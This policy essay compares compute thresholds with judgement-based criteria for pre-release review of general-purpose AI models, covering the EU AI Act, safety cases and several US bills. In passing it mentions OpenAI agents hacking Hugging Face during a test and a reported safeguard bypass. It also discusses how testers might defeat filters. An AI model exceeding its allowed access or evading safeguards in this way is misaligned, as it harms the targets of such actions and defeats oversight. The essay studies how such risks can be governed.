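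A purpose test is easier to apply to people who use AI than to AI models. A state can prosecute anyone who uses a model to build a weapon, whatever the model's size. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a reviewer to examine before release. On similar grounds, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should mostly target uses and their effects. One model's uses can range from screening job applicants to writing children's stories, which raise quite different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as compute and size, so rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

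That argument is convincing for hiring and lending, where regulators already have rules and can correct mistakes. It works less well for a catastrophe, since prosecution afterwards comes too late. It also leaves out cases with no customer, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test. Some review of the model itself is therefore still necessary.

Comparing quantities with purposes may still help developers check their customers. A customer who claims to be securing one hospital's network but asks a model to probe thousands of computers abroad is, like the ink maker with 300 tonnes of solvent, asking for more than the stated purpose requires.

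### Eight factors and no cutoff

Under American drug law, officials must consider eight factors when they place a drug in one of five schedules. The statute doesn't assign weights to the factors or use a dose or toxicity score to determine the schedule. The factors are the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge, the history and current pattern of abuse, the extent of that abuse, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether the drug is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug. The health department evaluates the science, and the Drug Enforcement Administration makes the decision.

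The health department applied these factors to marijuana and recommended Schedule I, the strictest, in a review that the drug agency published in 2016. In August 2023 it recommended Schedule III. The department had new evidence by then, but it had also changed its test for accepted medical use, so the result depended partly on how reviewers interpreted the criteria. President Biden had requested the 2023 review in October 2022, and the government formally proposed the change 19 months later, in May 2024. In an emergency, officials can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I after considering only three of the eight factors, and an AI regulator would need a similar shortcut.

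### The EU's presumption and Annex XIII

The EU's AI Act combines a number with criteria. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII tells the Commission what to consider:

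- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
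- the number of registered end users.

Most of these criteria concern how a developer built the model or how many people use it. Only the evaluation results directly measure what the model can do. The annex has no separate criterion for safeguards or for whether anyone can download the weights.

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for designation, and the provider has no duty to notify it. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

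The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, and no designation of a model below the threshold seems to be public. Developers therefore can't learn from earlier decisions how the Commission weighs one criterion against another, such as a strong test result against a small number of users.

### What a safety case adds

Annex XIII lists what officials should consider but doesn't require the developer to connect the evidence. The developer would have to do that in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

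A developer might claim, for example, that ordinary customers will not be able to use version 2 of its model to take over a defended company network during the next six months. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the skill even without safeguards. If the model has the skill, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop customers from using it. To do that, it also has to argue that skilled testers could not get past the filters in a reasonable time, that the developer would notice and ban an attacker, that thieves could not copy the weights, and that no group of accounts bypasses the filters.

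A reviewer checks whether the claim describes the product on sale, including its tools and users, and looks for routes the case has missed, such as the contractor accounts that Anthropic ran without its biological filters. For each test, the reviewer needs to know who ran it and how hard they tried to bring out the ability. The developer should hand over unfavourable results as well. The case should list the events that would void it, such as the release of a much better scaffold.

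Weak links add up. If an argument depends on five independent claims and the reviewer is 95% confident of each, the confidence that all five are true is:

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

A reviewer who approves each claim separately could easily miss this.

A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion that people have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards unresolved, and that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers are tempted to make a similar assumption, because they already want to release the model when they write the case.

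The use of a general-purpose model is hard to specify. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a task-specific system know what it is for and which inputs it will receive, and that different evaluators can reproduce the results. Tests of general abilities often have little in common with what people do with a model. A safety case for one use, such as repairing software at vetted companies, avoids much of this problem, but one for "anything the public asks" has to be split into separate arguments about particular harms, and someone has to decide which harms to include.

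### Review powers in American laws and bills

California's Senate Bill 53 leaves the main judgement to developers, and the state does not approve models before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A year after the law passed, California still had to settle how detailed developers' published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

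A narrow definition of an incident can keep evidence from reaching officials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while an earlier federal draft did not. California's reliance on actual harm may be partly why the Hugging Face hack fell below its reporting threshold.

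Three federal proposals would go further, but none had become law by December 5, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would review the model | Power over release |
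|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, with published frameworks and reports to the state | No approval required |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July with sponsors from both parties; since revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on December 3 | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
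| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The SAFE AI draft has the broadest review. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a set amount of human oversight. The draft would include civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold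 in that time.

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a definition can limit later review. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new Commerce Department official was to set the threshold so that it covered the developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. These were the right criteria, but the official could only raise the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

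The July bill defined a model's risk as acceptable if the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a reviewer expects $20 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the model adds a 1% chance of that catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 3% here, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

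The bill was better on access and on keeping methods current. Reviewers would have seen unredacted records and reported at least every six months. They would have lost their licence if their methods became obsolete, or if models they had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards and they had given no warning. But only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have needed such a reviewer.

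A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order restricting the model would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing. That requirement would have protected companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also have put the burden of missing evidence on the government, which is the opposite of the American rule on pesticides and children.

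None of these texts can show how well a review would work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes that the July bill created the responsible office in a single line of its definitions, then gave it a long list of regulations to write. The Institute for Security and Technology made a related point about an earlier federal proposal to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, review models before release. It said such a requirement has force only if the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Officials with the legal power to block a model may still lack the evidence or the willingness to do so.

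### A model below the compute line

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, mostly code:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

That is below the European threshold and about a fourteenth of the American one. The model is mediocre at history and medicine, but it succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, as Claude Mythos Preview did in one evaluation. The start-up sells access to the public and has 3,000 business users in the EU.

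Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would cover the model, even if a large developer had built it, because both apply their main duties to models above 10^26 operations. The July bill's emergency orders also applied only to those models, so the Commerce Secretary could not have issued one for this model even after an attack. MONITOR and SAFE AI would help only if their final definitions included such a model.

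In Europe, the Commission could designate the model. Its parameters, training data and compute all suggest that it is ordinary, and it has less than a third of the 10,000 business users that would create a presumption. Its evaluation results, autonomy and tools support designation. An official who simply counted criteria would not designate it. Designation seems the better answer, because how well the model knows history makes no difference to an attacker who can use it to take over a company's network. But the test under the Act is whether the model's capabilities or impact are *equivalent* to those of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't settle whether equivalence in one field is enough, so the start-up could reasonably contest the decision.

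The Commission would also have to learn about the model. The start-up has no duty to notify the Commission, so an outside tester or the scientific panel would need to notice the problem first.

A safety case would give a more useful result than a yes or no. The start-up can't argue that its model lacks the skill, since the model succeeded in most attempts, so it has to rely on its safeguards. If expert testers defeat these in 40 minutes, a reviewer should reject public access but might approve sales to vetted security companies that keep their own logs. A single compute threshold would have given officials no reason to consider that option.

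### The costs of judgement

Criteria give developers less warning than a numerical threshold does. A company can calculate its training compute before it buys any chips, but the start-up could not have known in advance whether the Commission would designate its model. Publishing decisions with reasons would let later developers compare their models with earlier ones. This would help only slowly, though, and a decision about a model from 2026 may be of little use in judging one from 2028.

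Reviewers will also disagree. If two of them each reach the right answer 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about a quarter of cases. A regulator can measure how often they disagree by giving both the same files, and can send close cases to a third reviewer. It can't eliminate the disagreement without reducing the criteria to a formula, which brings back the original problem with fixed lists and numbers.

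Discretion can be dangerous because officials may approve a model for its developer's political importance or block one over a single alarming report. When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no agreed criteria for judging how much the reported bypass mattered. Stated criteria and a right of appeal would not prevent every such mistake, but they would let a company contest a decision on specific grounds.

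The shortage of suitable reviewers may be the hardest problem. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so demand is rising before any of the three bills has passed. The few suitable people move between the same institutions. Of those who worked on or advised *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't imply bad faith, but a regulator would have trouble finding reviewers who had never worked for a developer and never expected to.

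Reviewers also depend on evidence that the developer holds. If the developer chooses and pays its reviewer, as in the July bill, a lenient reviewer may attract more business. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, though perhaps only after something has gone wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment might be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. That approach would work better for those five than for an unknown start-up.

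### Numbers to select, criteria to decide

Reviewing every model in depth is impractical. Suppose developers release 500 notable models a year, and a proper review takes five experts six weeks, or 30 person-weeks. Reviewing them all would take 15,000 person-weeks, a year's work for about 330 experts. If a simple screen selected 40 of them for review, 26 experts would be enough.

A hybrid design would therefore use numbers to choose models for review and criteria to decide what happens to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar, using tonnages to decide where inspectors go and a purpose test to define a weapon. The EU's AI Act comes close, but its threshold only catches models with high compute. A short capability test should also be able to trigger a review. At about $10 per attempt, the average cost in AISI's long hacking runs, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would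 cost $5,000 per model, or $2.5 million for all 500 models. Such a test would have flagged the hypothetical start-up's model before anyone used it to attack a company.

Wang and colleagues want regulators to use technical proxies sparingly, and here a proxy only selects models for review. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the unselected models to look for dangerous models that the screens miss. If they found one in a sample of 20, they would estimate about 23 among all 460 unselected models. The sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 100, but even this estimate would be better evidence of how well the screens work than any statute provides.

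The law also has to specify what happens during a review. An approval system like MONITOR's makes the developer wait, while a system of emergency orders leaves the model on sale until officials act. A middle course would let the developer release a model under review to vetted users with strict safeguards, set a deadline for the full review, and require written reasons for the decision. The developer still couldn't predict the result, but it would know before training which numbers trigger a review and what it could sell in the meantime.
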